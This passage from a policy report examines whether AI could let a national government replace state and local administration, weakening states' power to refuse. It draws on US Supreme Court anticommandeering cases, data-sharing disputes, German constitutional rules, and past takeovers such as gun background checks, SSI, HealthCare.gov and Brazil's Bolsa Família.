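AI could still weaken a sheriff's position without making any arrests. Suppose that collecting someone from a jail takes one officer-hour, while finding and arresting the same person on the street takes ten, eight of them spent searching. The sheriff's refusal adds nine hours of work for ICE. If AI eliminated the search, the street arrest would take two hours and the refusal would add only one. Robots could in theory do the remaining work. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour and could eventually cost less than $1, but they add that robots would need to improve significantly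 before they could match people at every task.

Different kinds of evidence test different parts of the argument.

| Claim | Evidence that tests it | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal matters because labour is scarce | Past takeovers of state administration; immigration enforcement where local police refuse to help | The national government had enough staff and still needed the states |
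| AI can supply the labour | Tests of AI on administrative tasks; field studies of technology that replaces or checks local officials | The systems make too many serious errors, or local officials keep their discretion |
| The centre can get the data | National attempts to collect benefit, tax and voter records | States or courts keep essential records out of reach |
| The centre can get the authority | Constitutions, statutes and court rulings | The law reserves an essential step for state or local staff |
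| The centre can be physically present | Arrests outside jails; the staffing of polling stations | The work still needs large numbers of local people |
| Refusal stops mattering | Comparisons of places that cooperate and places that refuse, once the centre has AI | Refusal still changes the result |

The last comparison would be the most convincing, but it requires a national government that already uses capable AI. A takeover that predates AI can show whether a shortage of staff was the real obstacle, but not whether AI would have made up the shortage.

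### Labour may not be what is scarce

National cannabis law is a good reason to doubt the first premise. Nearly half the states license shops to sell a drug that national law still bans. Cost is one reason the Justice Department has not closed them, according to a 2025 article in *Regulation*, the magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, and fear of a political backlash is another. Congress has separately used a spending law to shield medical cannabis programmes. The shops have state licences and fixed addresses, so prosecutors hardly need AI to find them. More labour would make prosecutions cheaper but would not remove the risk of a backlash.

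A defender of the argument could reply that AI might also reduce the political backlash. A government able to enforce any law could do so selectively, as Davidson and colleagues fear, and choose targets with little political support. This reply is reasonable for policies that fall on unpopular minorities, but weaker for policies that affect millions of voters, such as closing every cannabis shop in California. The argument about AI is therefore strongest where the national executive already wants to act, expects little backlash, and lacks only the staff.

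### National officials and AI suppliers can refuse too

*Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) finds that national agencies rely heavily on private companies for their AI, so the companies that build and run the central system might gain some of the leverage that states lose. Anthropic has already tested this leverage by refusing to drop its limits on the use of its AI for surveillance and weapons, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Toda Peace Institute's *When the guardrails come off* reports that Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026, arguing that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

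The dispute shows that a supplier can refuse and that refusing can be expensive. But a supplier's refusal is a weaker obstacle than refusal by the states, because the government needs only one willing supplier. It may not need any. Rozenshtein notes that Meta could not stop DOGE from using Llama, since anyone can download the model and run it. National officials could still resist, but a central system would need fewer of them, and the president can replace many of those who object. A few companies and technical teams would also be much easier to pressure than the thousands of local offices that Landau and colleagues cite in their case for federalism.

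The national government could also come to depend on the software instead. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares AI to the secretaries of old imperial courts, who gained power by controlling what the ruler read. Its example is Australia's Robodebt, an automated scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients and left them to prove the notices wrong. The paper argues that the scheme shielded ministers from complaints that would have overwhelmed a human bureaucracy much sooner. Local officials hear such complaints first, so a national government has good reason to be wary of replacing them. But this gives governors little bargaining power, because a cabinet that doesn't know its policy is failing has no reason to make concessions.

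### States can use AI themselves

State and local governments are adopting AI too. The Roosevelt Institute (2025), a progressive think tank, cites a 2023 survey in which mayors reported that only 2 percent of cities were using it, and a 2024 survey in which more than half of senior government workers, including state and local ones, said they used it regularly. The surveys covered different groups and different questions, so comparing them doesn't measure growth, and both are now old. They still suggest that national agencies won't be the only ones using AI.

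AI could help a state run its programmes better and challenge national decisions in court faster. In the bargaining model, better administration makes the state's cooperation more valuable, which gives the state more leverage unless the national government can match it, for example by buying the same software. Legal challenges are more promising because they don't depend on the national government needing the state's staff.

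States also have power over the companies that make AI. Tech Policy Press' *States are the stewards of the people's trust in AI* points to their purchasing budgets, their attorneys general and their ability to act jointly through interstate compacts. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that states and localities regulate the electricity and water that AI data centres need. A national government that replaced county caseworkers with AI could therefore come to depend on state utility commissions.

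Refusing permits for new data centres would be a clumsy way for a state to bargain over food aid. Existing ones would keep running, and companies could build in a more welcoming state. Congress could also override state rules on data centres, though The Regulatory Review's article urges it not to. Several states with a large share of the country's data centres might have real leverage if they acted together, but they would risk their own tax revenue and jobs.

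## What the law lets states refuse and lets national governments take over

Software that decided food-aid claims as well as a county caseworker would be of little use to a president who had no legal power to use it. American law is fairly clear about what states may refuse to do, because the Supreme Court has decided three major cases on the question since 1992. The law on what the national government may do without the states is scattered across statutes, budget rules and the constitution's provisions on elections.

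### Three cases about refusal

*New York v. United States* (1992) concerned the disposal of low-level radioactive waste. From 1979 only Nevada, Washington and South Carolina had sites for it, and their governors were restricting the sites or planning to close them. In a 1985 act based on a plan by the National Governors' Association, Congress gave the other states seven years to make their own arrangements. States that met the act's deadlines received money. If a state missed them, the three sites could charge its waste producers more and eventually turn them away. A state that still had no arrangement by 1996 had to take ownership of the waste if a producer asked, and compensate producers for any losses if it failed to collect the waste.

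New York chose five possible sites in two counties, residents objected, and the state and both counties sued. The Court upheld the payments and the charges but struck down the ownership rule. According to the opinion reprinted in Oregon State University's *Constraints on Congressional Power*, Congress could neither make a state take ownership of private companies' waste nor order it to regulate, so it could not make the state choose between the two. New York officials had supported the act, but Justia's *New York v. United States* notes that this made no difference. The Court saw the limit on Congress as protecting individuals, so state officials could not waive it.

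*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule from state legislatures to individual officers. The Brady Act of 1993 required background checks on handgun buyers. Until a national computer system was ready, local police chiefs and sheriffs had to make a reasonable effort, within five business days, to find out whether a sale would be illegal. Two sheriffs, Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona, sued and won by five votes to four.

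The national government had argued that the checks were routine work with no policymaking. The majority doubted this, since a sheriff had to decide how much effort was reasonable, and said it would not matter even if it were true. The ruling therefore lets states refuse national orders to do even simple clerical work. But software can replace that work most easily, so the right to refuse it may not be worth much.

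In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a 1992 act that barred most states from authorizing betting on sports. SCOTUSblog reports that New Jersey could have gained an exemption by setting up betting in its casinos within a year, but it waited until 2012 to legalize it, and the college athletics association and four professional leagues sued. Constitution Annotated's *Tenth Amendment* (2022), part of an official commentary on the US constitution, explains that the justices saw no real difference between ordering a state to pass a law and forbidding it to pass one. They also gave three reasons for the anticommandeering rule: it balances power between the two levels of government, it shows voters whom to blame for a policy, and it stops Congress from passing the cost of its programmes to the states.

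### What the national government may still do

In each case Congress had a lawful way to pursue its policy without the states. New York accepted that Congress could regulate waste producers directly and override state rules. Federal employees could have run the handgun checks, and Congress could have banned sports betting itself. The anticommandeering rule lets a state withhold its own staff, but it does not stop federal staff or software from doing the same work.

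The justices in *Printz* disagreed about how the rule would affect national power, as the excerpts in the National Constitution Center's *Printz v. United States* show. Justice Scalia, for the majority, argued that national power would grow "immeasurably" if the national government could use the police of fifty states "at no cost to itself". On this reasoning, the rule protects people partly by making the national government pay for its own enforcement. Justice Stevens, in dissent, thought the rule would backfire because a national government that could not call on state officials would build "vast national bureaucracies".

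Congress has mostly not built those bureaucracies, but AI could make them much cheaper. Scalia also worried that Congress could get around the president by using state officers, whom the president doesn't control. A central AI system under presidential control would instead increase the president's power.

A lack of capacity has held back presidents before. *States in the Separation of Powers* (Young 2025) gives the example of Herbert Hoover, who had organized huge relief efforts in Europe after the First World War. When the Depression began in 1929, he could not do the same at home, less because of the courts than because the national government lacked the means to direct the economy.

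### Limits on acting alone

Since 1937 the Supreme Court has let Congress regulate most of the economy. Young argues that the states' main protection is now the difficulty of passing a national law. A bill has to pass both houses of Congress, whose members answer to voters in particular states, and usually needs the president's signature. Executive orders and agency decisions avoid this process, so Young sees law made that way as a primary threat to the states. A president who wants to take over state work without new legislation has to find the authority in existing statutes.

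Many of those statutes assign the work to the states. The food-aid law, for example, has states certify households. Young points out that federal agencies can generally cut off a state's funds or suspend its role in a programme. But if the Department of Agriculture suspended Ohio's role in food aid, nobody would have the authority to approve claims there. Courts have also become more reluctant to read new powers into old laws. Under the "major questions" doctrine, they reject a large expansion of an agency's authority if Congress is unlikely to have intended it.

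This legal obstacle disappears where the federal government can take over a state's role, as the EPA can with vehicle inspections. ICE also needs no state's permission to make immigration arrests. AI would probably reduce the states' leverage soonest in programmes like these, where the remaining obstacles are practical.

Congress's control of spending also limits what a president can do. Under the Constitution, the executive may spend only what Congress has appropriated, and federal law requires agencies to spend it on the purposes Congress chose. Hiring tens of thousands of federal caseworkers would take a large new appropriation, which Congress could refuse, but a software contract might fit within an agency's existing technology budget. Cheap AI could therefore weaken this limit, though a court might still find that Congress never funded the task.

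Elections have separate rules. Under the Elections Clause, in Article I of the constitution, state legislatures set the times, places and manner of elections to Congress, and Congress may change those rules by law. The clause gives the president no such power. A president can sign or veto an election bill and enforce the laws Congress has passed, but cannot write new election rules by executive order. This limit matters in the lawsuits over voter rolls discussed later in this report.

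Congress has more power over state officials in elections than in other fields, so election officials have less protection from it than sheriffs do. In the 1990s, federal appeals courts upheld the National Voter Registration Act, which requires states to have their employees offer voter registration at motor vehicle offices. The courts reasoned that the Elections Clause lets Congress impose such duties.

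Congress could probably set up a national voter roll for congressional elections. But the Constitution lets states decide who may vote in those elections, within limits such as the ban on racial discrimination, so the roll would have to apply fifty sets of rules. State legislatures decide how to choose presidential electors, and the Constitution expressly gives Congress control only over the timing.

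A national government that cannot do the work alone may try to buy or force the states' help. Congress can attach conditions to grants, but the conditions must serve the general welfare, be clear, relate to the programme's purpose, require nothing unconstitutional and leave states a real choice. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not threaten to end a state's existing Medicaid funding for refusing to extend the programme to more people. States that refused would have lost a large part of their budgets, and the expansion changed Medicaid more than states could have expected when they joined.

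The Constitution Annotated calls this the only case in which the Court has struck down a use of Congress's spending power. A state that faces a smaller threat can't count on the same result. A state has a better argument if the executive added the condition on its own, because the spending power belongs to Congress.

### Records that states hold

A central system for deciding claims or finding people also needs data, and the states hold much of it. *Data Federalism* (Fahey 2022) describes a large market in which governments trade personal information for grants, policy promises or other data. Governments also build "data pools" that several of them can search, such as the National Crime Information Center, which combines arrest records and fingerprints, and the National Directory of New Hires, which holds wage and employment records.

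Congress has written few of the rules for these exchanges. Officials mostly set the terms in interagency agreements, some of which they never publish. A state official can therefore hand over a dataset with much less scrutiny than a transfer of public money or land would get.

When a state stops sharing data, the national government keeps every copy it already has, whereas it loses the work of any caseworkers the state withdraws. The state's remaining leverage over data comes from withholding updates. These are valuable for benefits and immigration enforcement, because people move and change jobs, but much less so for fingerprints, which stay the same for life.

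Fahey's best example of a state losing control is Secure Communities, a programme the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began in 2008. States agreed to let DHS check the fingerprints of people arrested by local police. In return, DHS promised to prioritise deporting people with serious criminal records. Either side could withdraw with thirty days' notice. When several states and localities tried to leave, DHS cancelled all the agreements but continued the programme. It could do this because police already sent the fingerprints to the FBI to check criminal histories, and the FBI passed them to DHS. A state could opt out only by giving up the FBI checks that its police relied on.

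Fahey compares this to the Medicaid case, with data in place of money. The states never brought that claim, and a court might have rejected it, since judges have applied the limits on coercion only to grants.

It is also unclear whether the national government may order a state to hand over records. Schwartz (2026), in *Data Privacy Federalism 3.0*, points out that the Supreme Court has never decided whether the anticommandeering rule covers personal data. The majority in *Printz* expressly left open whether laws that only require states to provide information are constitutional.

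Three years later, in *Reno v. Condon*, the Court upheld a law that restricted how states could sell or disclose drivers' personal information. The law also applied to private resellers, and the justices treated the states as owners of databases. SCOCAblog's *Applying the Youngstown Three Scenario Model to Federalism Conflicts* cites this exception, for laws that treat states and private parties alike, as one reason commandeering is hard to prove. But the law in *Reno* required states to keep information private, so the case is weak support for ordering them to hand it over.

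Lower courts have disagreed, mostly in cases about a federal statute that bars states and cities from restricting the exchange of immigration information with national agencies. Fahey thinks data deserves the same protection as staff, because a state that shares records is choosing to make another government's policy possible, and ordering it to share them resembles seizing its land or money. Fahey also cites the legal scholar Robert Mikos, who argues that gathering and reporting information is part of enforcing the law, so an order to report puts state employees to work for the national government.

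These arguments are strong when the national government wants millions of records for a new purpose, but weaker for small reporting duties. The majority in *Printz* mentioned a federal law that requires police to report missing children, and a broad rule letting states withhold data could put laws like that in doubt. Even if the states won completely, Congress could still make data sharing a condition of grants.

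In March 2025, without waiting for an answer, the president ordered agencies to seek "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data held by contractors. States have since had considerable success in court, but mostly under other laws. In December 2025, after an earlier order that relied on administrative law, a judge barred the health department from giving DHS sensitive medical information about Medicaid patients. Schwartz counts the case largely as a success for the states. But the judge let the department share basic biographical, contact and location details, which are probably what an agency needs most to find people.

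A lawsuit over truck drivers' records followed a similar pattern. In August 2026 national agencies demanded the records from a nonprofit that stores them for the states, and 21 states sued. A week later a judge temporarily blocked the transfer of more than 17 million people's records. According to Just Security's *States Can Fight Federal Overreach by Protecting State Data*, the states relied partly on their contracts with the nonprofit and on the rule that grant conditions must be clear. They do not seem to have raised the anticommandeering rule. As long as states can win on narrower grounds, the Supreme Court may have little reason to settle the broader anticommandeering question. The food-aid lawsuits, covered later, raise similar issues.

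### Germany's rules are nearly the reverse

American states may refuse to administer national law, but Congress can often have someone else do it. German states generally have to administer national law, but the national government can't easily take the work away from them.

Article 84 of Germany's Basic Law lets the national government check whether the states are following the national laws they carry out. The national finance ministry can give state tax offices instructions about the national taxes they collect. If a state fails in its duties, Article 37 lets the national government compel it to fulfill them, with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber in which the state governments vote. No national government has ever used that power.

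Under Article 108, moving income tax collection to a national agency would require a national law, the Bundesrat's consent and a substantial improvement in how the tax laws work. An excellent AI system might meet the last requirement, but the state governments could still vote against the move in the Bundesrat, whereas American governors have no such vote in Congress.

German courts have enforced this division even when both levels of government wanted to work together. In 2007 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that job centres jointly run by the national employment agency and municipalities were unconstitutional. Parliament had to amend the Basic Law in 2010 to keep them.

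Article 87 offers a possible way to bypass the states by allowing the national parliament to create a central authority, without the Bundesrat's consent, in any field where it can legislate. The Constitutional Court has limited this to tasks that one office can perform for the whole country without local branches or help from state authorities. That excludes a lot of work with the public. If AI let one office interview claimants and decide millions of cases, more tasks might qualify. This is speculative, and it would not apply to tax collection, which has its own article.

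Monitoring would need less legal change because the finance ministry can already instruct state tax offices. A system that checked their decisions closely would make that power much more effective. German law protects the states' role in administration more than their discretion.

### Limits on data sharing

Just Security recommends that American states audit the data they hold, stop transfers they do not have to make, and act together to set conditions on the rest. Many states do not know all the data they hold or where it goes. Some have started to block ICE from using Nlets, a network through which police forces exchange records such as driver's licence photographs, while staying in the network. A May 2025 order by the governor of Illinois bars state agencies from giving the national government autism-related data about a person unless that person consents or the law requires it. The order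 responded to the national health secretary's plan for an autism database.

Audits are expensive, as Just Security concedes, and sharing less data carries risks for law enforcement. A state that withholds its records may also lose access to other states' records. The Illinois order makes an exception for legally required disclosures. Such an exception is hard to avoid, but it means Congress could override much of the order's protection by passing a law. A state also can't withhold what the national government can get from employers or buy from data companies.

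States can also use secrecy against their own residents. In 1960 Congress gave the attorney general access to voting records because southern officials were keeping Black citizens off the rolls. A rule that let states refuse every request would have made that discrimination harder to prove.

Limits on reuse would avoid some of these problems. A state could keep sending food-aid records for fraud checks on the condition that nobody used them for deportations. But the state would have to trust the national government to comply, and written agreements did not protect the states in Secure Communities. To be effective, a limit on reuse would probably need to be in a federal statute that lets states sue.

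### Requiring Congress to authorize powerful AI

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter want stronger congressional checks on the executive's use of AI. One such check would be a law barring federal agencies from using high-capability AI unless Congress had authorized it. This would protect states, because a president could no longer take over their work by contracting for software. Congress would have to approve the change, and if its members could not agree, the states would keep the work.

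Congressional gridlock is also the main argument against the idea. According to Schwartz, Congress has passed almost no privacy legislation, while the states have passed a great deal. If agencies had to wait for Congress, they might go years without tools that every bank and many states were using. The delay would hurt people applying for old-age pensions, and the law would not protect any state's leverage in that case, because a national agency already pays those pensions.

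"High-capability" would also be hard to define. Models improve so quickly that a threshold based on computing power or test scores could soon cover ordinary office software, and a large system could be built from many smaller models that each fell below it. A narrower law could require authorization for any system, however capable, that decides cases a statute assigns to the states or routinely re-examines the states' decisions. That would cover monitoring as well as substitution, and the pension office could still buy what it needs.

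Neither version would restrain a president whose party controlled Congress and wanted the same takeover. A president who hoped to use AI this way could also veto the bill, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto. The law would therefore be easiest to enact before any president had a particular takeover in mind.

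## Past cases of governments taking over or routing around state administration

Congress has authorized national takeovers of state work before, without AI. Three American cases show what a takeover requires. They involve background checks on gun buyers, cash benefits for poor people who are old or disabled, and the health insurance marketplaces of the 2010 Affordable Care Act (ACA). In a fourth case, the national governments of Brazil and Argentina both tried to bypass governors by working with mayors.

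| Case | Who did the work before | What the national government did | What it still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun background checks, US, 1998 | Local police chiefs and sheriffs | Opened a central computer system | Court, warrant and mental health records that states held |
| Supplemental Security Income, US, 1974 | State and local welfare offices | Moved recipients to a national agency | State agencies to decide who was disabled, and state money for higher benefits |
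| ACA marketplaces, US, 2013 | Nobody, since the marketplaces were new | Built a website for states that declined to build their own | State insurance regulators and Medicaid agencies |
| Family benefits, Brazil and Argentina, from 2003 | A mixture of national, state and local schemes | Worked through municipalities | Municipal staff and, in Argentina, the provinces' consent |

### Background checks on gun buyers

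*Printz* ended compulsory checks by local police chiefs in 1997, before the national replacement was ready. The FBI opened that replacement, the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), on 30 November 1998, five years after the Brady Act became law. A dealer phones in the buyer's name, date of birth and a few other details, and the system searches three national databases. Two, which hold criminal histories and lists of wanted people, already existed. The third was a new index of people barred from owning guns for other reasons, such as a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces.

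According to GAO's *Gun Control* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the FBI's contract staff at two call centres could tell a dealer to go ahead or to wait, but only FBI examiners could read a criminal record and refuse a sale. The FBI ran out of time to test the background check system's security before the deadline Congress had set, so the system opened with interim approval. On the first day callers got busy signals, and one dealer's request for 99 checks took up a part-time employee's whole four-hour shift, according to Route Fifty's *New criminal background check system for gun dealers draws on three databases* (1999). In eight of its first twelve months, the system missed its target of being available 98 percent of the time.

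Missing records were a harder problem than busy phone lines. Ekstrand (2000) reported in *Gun Control*, testimony for the same audit agency, that about 72 percent of the FBI's checks produced an approval within 30 seconds. Many of the rest were delayed because a state's records showed an arrest for a serious crime but not the outcome. A conviction bars someone from buying a gun, while an arrest alone does not, so an examiner had to contact the local court and rely on a clerk to look up the case. If the FBI had no answer after three business days, the dealer could legally complete the sale.

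In the first ten months, 2,519 people who bought guns this way later turned out to be prohibited buyers. The FBI moved to get the gun back an average of 25 business days after the first inquiry. Loesch (2000), the FBI official in charge, told the Senate in *The National Instant Criminal Background Check System* that by June 2000 the FBI knew of 6,084 such buyers among more than 180,000 checks that had passed the deadline. Loesch could not say how many others there were, because most of those checks never reached a definite answer.

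Checks that took more than a day were almost 20 times as likely as the average check to involve a prohibited buyer. Ekstrand's figures imply that these slower checks made up about 2 percent of all checks but 38 percent of refusals. Computers therefore handled most checks, but much of the policy's value depended on calls to county courthouses.

States that ran their own background checks on gun buyers could search records that the FBI could not. Virginia refused 51 sales in nine months using a state mental health database that was closed to the FBI. In Colorado, the FBI approved a sale to someone under a restraining order, who used the gun to kill three children. State officials said a Colorado agency could have found the order, but the state had stopped running its own checks to save money. It resumed them after the killings. FBI examiners also misread state laws and records. About 22 percent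 of the appeals they had decided by late 1999 succeeded, and these misreadings accounted for 42 percent of the reversals with a known reason.

At first, 15 states ran all their own background checks on gun buyers, 11 ran some of them, and 24 left them all to the FBI. State agencies still did about half the work, but the FBI charged nothing for its checks, so a state had little financial reason to keep paying for its own. The Congressional Sportsmen's Foundation, a hunting advocacy group, lists 13 states that run all their checks, six that share them with the FBI, and 31 that leave them to the FBI in its guide *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS)*.

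The FBI could not force states to send records for the new index. After a year the index held just over a million records, about 90 percent of them from the national immigration agency. Some state laws barred the sharing of mental health records, and some states worried that the FBI would use their data for other purposes. The FBI drafted an agreement that would let states delete their records if that happened. The national government also spent about $293 million on grants to improve state criminal records between 1995 and 1999. Loesch reported that the number of records available to NICS that included a case outcome rose by almost 80 percent between 1993 and 1999.

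Progress on mental health records took longer. The Congressional Sportsmen's Foundation reports that 19 states had sent fewer than 100 by the end of 2012, but only two were below that number in 2021. State submissions are still voluntary, according to *NICS Reporting Procedures*, a guide from the gun-control group Giffords. Regulatory text in the Department of Justice's *Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022* (2024) includes a standard reply for checks that have found nothing disqualifying but in which a state or local agency has not responded.

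A sheriff who refuses to run background checks no longer has any leverage, because the gun sale goes through the FBI anyway. The national government still depends on state records, but when states have withheld them, it has mostly been because of cost or privacy law, and rarely to bargain. AI could reduce some of this dependence, for instance by reading scanned court files or interpreting fifty sets of gun laws, but it could not recover an outcome that no court recorded or open a database that a state keeps closed.

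### Supplemental Security Income

Until 1974, states ran the cash benefits for poor people who were old, blind or disabled, and the national government paid part of the cost. Trout and Mattson's *A 10-Year Review of the Supplemental Security Income Program* describes 1,300 separate jurisdictions with differing eligibility rules and payment systems. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) replaced these programmes with a single national one. President Nixon signed the law on 30 October 1972, giving the Social Security Administration, the agency that pays old-age pensions, fourteen months to prepare.

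Goodman-Bacon and Schmidt (2018), in *Federalizing Benefits*, trace this takeover to a fight over a different policy. The states had not refused to do the work. Nixon wanted a national minimum income for families with children, and would have left states in charge of benefits for old and disabled people. Senator Russell Long disliked the family plan, and to help defeat it he proposed a fully national programme for old and disabled people. The change also saved many states money, so they had less reason to resist than they would if a president took over a programme to overrule them.

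Congress chose the Social Security Administration because it already had offices across the country and a system for making monthly payments. Congress also simplified the work. Under some of the old programmes, a social worker had drawn up a budget for each applicant. SSI instead set a flat amount, initially $140 a month for a single person, and subtracted most other income. A national agency could apply that rule to millions of people much more easily than it could assess each household's budget. AI might make this kind of simplification unnecessary, which would let a central agency take over programmes that depend on individual circumstances.

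In January 1974 the agency paid 3.2 million people, all but about 150,000 of whom had come from state programmes. The January payments used the old basic rate of $130 a month because Nixon did not sign the law raising it to $140 until 31 December. Martha Derthick, a political scientist who wrote a history of the launch, describes computer breakdowns, crowded offices and payments that were wrong or never arrived. The agency's early quality reviews found errors in roughly a quarter of cases.

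The number of recipients grew by 24.3 percent to 4 million by December, according to the Social Security Administration's *Growth of the Supplemental Security Income Program in 1974*. In Virginia it almost doubled. Some of the new recipients were disabled children, whom the old state programmes for disabled people had not covered, and others came from other welfare programmes. Goodman-Bacon and Schmidt compared states where SSI raised benefits by different amounts, and estimated that three in four of the people drawn into SSI by the higher benefits had moved from another programme. States paid some or all of the cost of those other programmes, so these moves shifted more of the cost to the national government.

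States still paid $1.4 billion of the $5.3 billion in SSI benefits in 1974, mostly to keep payments above the national minimum, although the national government reimbursed some of this. Congress had required states to protect the income of people who transferred from state programmes, or lose Medicaid funding. The Social Security Administration offered to pay out these supplements free of charge, and most of the money went through it. Illinois accepted at first but went back to making the payments itself in October 1974.

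States also kept the job of deciding who was disabled. State agencies decide this for both SSI and Social Security's disability insurance, using national rules and money. That arrangement gave the states leverage a decade after the takeover. Starting in 1981, the Reagan administration had the agencies re-examine disability cases, and hundreds of thousands of people were notified that their benefits would end. Several governors, including those of New York and Massachusetts, told their agencies to stop removing people, and courts ordered other states to use more generous standards. By 1984, about half the states were no longer following national policy. The administration suspended the reviews that April, and Congress changed the rules later that year.

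Lawsuits and public anger contributed to that retreat, along with the states' refusal. But the episode shows that a national agency can take over a programme's offices, its payments and most of its cost, and still face resistance from the people who make one essential decision.

### Insurance marketplaces and Medicaid expansion

The ACA had two main ways of covering people without insurance, and only one had a federal fallback. Each state could set up a marketplace, or exchange, where people compare private insurance plans and claim a subsidy. If a state declined, the law required the federal health department to run one there. The other way was to expand Medicaid, which states administer.

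Only sixteen states and the District of Columbia set up their own marketplaces for 2014. The other thirty-four left all or most of the work to the national government, although seven agreed to handle some tasks as partners. Two states with their own marketplaces also used the national website, HealthCare.gov, so it had to serve thirty-six states. Congress had given states generous grants to build marketplaces but had set aside no money specifically for the national one. The health department drew on other funds, and from 2014 it charged insurers 3.5 percent of the premiums on plans they sold through the national marketplace.

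HealthCare.gov opened on 1 October 2013 and failed almost immediately. Officials' notes recorded six enrolments on the first day. Visitors had to create an account before they could compare plans, and the account system could not handle the demand. Dozens of contractors had built different parts of the site, no company was responsible for making them work together, and full testing had begun only shortly before the launch.

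The administration then put one contractor in charge, brought in engineers from technology companies and added computing capacity. By 1 December it reported that it had fixed more than 400 faults and that the site could handle 50,000 users at once. By the end of the first enrolment period in spring 2014, 8 million people across the country had chosen a plan, about 5.4 million of them through the national marketplace. Some states did worse, including Oregon, which never got its own website working properly and switched to HealthCare.gov for the following year. The failures probably had more to do with how governments buy and manage software than with which level of government was in charge.

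The ACA's wording later threatened this fallback. One passage offered subsidies for plans bought through an exchange "established by the State", and opponents argued that this excluded customers of the national marketplace. The Supreme Court rejected this reading in *King v. Burwell* (2015), by six votes to three. Under the opposite ruling, the national marketplace could still have sold plans in states that had declined to build their own exchanges, but without subsidies.

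The national marketplace also continued to rely on state officials. State insurance departments license the companies that sell plans, and most departments review premiums. Applicants with very low incomes usually have to go to the state's Medicaid agency, which decides or confirms whether they qualify.

When the Supreme Court made Medicaid expansion optional for states in 2012, the national government had no fallback, because it had no authority to enrol people in states that refused. Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia had expanded Medicaid by January 2014, and forty states had by 2025. In most of the remaining states, adults below the poverty line who did not qualify for Medicaid also got no marketplace subsidy, because Congress had assumed that Medicaid would cover them. In 2021 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have temporarily subsidized private plans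 for these adults, but it failed in the Senate.

Florida refused to build an insurance marketplace or expand Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act. The federal government ran the marketplace instead, and nearly a million Floridians chose plans through HealthCare.gov in the first enrolment period. But because the state did not expand Medicaid, many of its poorest adults got no coverage.

The lack of a fallback also gave states more bargaining power. Arkansas won permission to use Medicaid money to buy private insurance for most of the people it newly covered, and Indiana won permission to charge many of them monthly contributions. The administration also made concessions over marketplaces, such as later deadlines and the partnership arrangement, but it could open one without the state's agreement.

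This comparison is unusually good because it covers the same states, the same law and the same years. But a state could leave its marketplace to Washington for free, while expanding Medicaid would eventually require it to pay 10 percent of the cost of covering the new group. Some states might therefore have refused to expand Medicaid even if the national government had been able to step in.

### Governors and mayors in Brazil and Argentina

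Brazil's national government bypassed state governments by handing the work of running Bolsa Família to municipalities. The programme pays poor families a monthly sum if they meet conditions such as sending their children to school and having them vaccinated. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva created it by decree in October 2003, and the national congress turned the decree into law the following January. *Avoiding Governors* (Fenwick 2009) reports that the programme reached 11.1 million families by 2006 and that all 5,564 municipalities had chosen to join.

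Lula built on earlier programmes. Brasília and Campinas had tried similar payments from 1995, and the national government had later created several schemes. Before Bolsa Família merged four of them, a poor family might have had to register separately at four offices. The new programme used a single national register, one ministry and a bank card. At one point the ministry was entering up to 100,000 families a day. Running the programme cost about 6 percent of the value of the benefits. The national budget for cash payments nearly doubled between 2004 and 2006, to 6.39 billion reais.

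Most of this technology would have been available to other countries, but Brazil's mayors set it apart. The 1988 constitution recognized municipalities as members of the federation in their own right, and a 1993 law made them responsible for carrying out anti-poverty programmes. After 1995 the national government closed state-owned banks and restricted state borrowing, which left governors with less money to use as leverage over mayors. Brazil's many weak parties also gave mayors a reason to cooperate with a president from another party, since they could claim some credit for a popular benefit.

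Argentina's president, Néstor Kirchner, tried the same approach in 2003 with a similar programme, Programa Familias. *The Institutional Feasibility of National-Local Policy Collaboration* (Fenwick 2010) reports that by 2006 the programme reached only 372,000 households in 232 of the country's 1,930 local governments. Argentina had about a fifth of Brazil's population, so matching Brazil's coverage would have meant reaching more than 2 million households.

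Argentine municipalities depend on their provinces for legal powers and much of their money. Mayors who worked with the president against the governor's wishes could expect to lose funds, and officials Fenwick interviewed called doing so "fiscal suicide". Provinces that objected to the people chosen to run the programme locally kept it out. Kirchner also needed the governors' political support, which made it hard to close an older benefit programme that provincial and local politicians used to reward supporters.

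Brazil's national government still depends on local staff, but it now pays them for results. Phillips (2026), in *Pro-Poor Governance*, explains that municipalities keep the register up to date and check whether families meet the school and health conditions. Since 2006 the ministry has scored each municipality on these tasks. In simplified form, using the rules from late 2023:

Score = ½ × (share of registered households updated in the past two years) + ¼ × (share of children with school information) + ¼ × (share of people with health information)

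Monthly payment in reais = 4 × (number of updated households) × score

Suppose a town has 10,000 registered households and has updated the records of 8,000. It has school information for 90 percent of the children and health information for 80 percent of the people it must check. Its score is 0.4 + 0.225 + 0.2 = 0.825, so it receives 26,400 reais a month. If it updates another 1,000 households' records, its score rises to 0.875 and its monthly payment to 31,500 reais. But if its updating rate falls to 55 percent or below, its score drops to zero and it gets only a minimum payment. The town has wide discretion over how to spend the money.

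The poorest municipalities respond most strongly. Phillips found that in 2023 the least developed tenth scored well above the most developed tenth, even though their administrations were weaker. The average score, adjusted for changes in penalties and gaps in the data, rose from 0.713 in 2006 to 0.857 in 2024. Each of these towns is too small to threaten the programme by refusing, and most need the money. The ministry also pays families directly, so a mayor who stops cooperating damages the national records but cannot delay the benefits. Rerouting therefore left the national government dependent on local work but gave individual mayors very little leverage.

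Governors may have lost less than Fenwick's account suggests. Fenwick called the states the biggest losers because they could neither distribute the money nor claim credit for it. But *Conditional Cash Transfers and Voting Behavior in Brazil* (2017) finds that the programme helped incumbent governors and hurt incumbent mayors, so governors can apparently gain votes from a programme they don't control.

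### What the comparison can and cannot show

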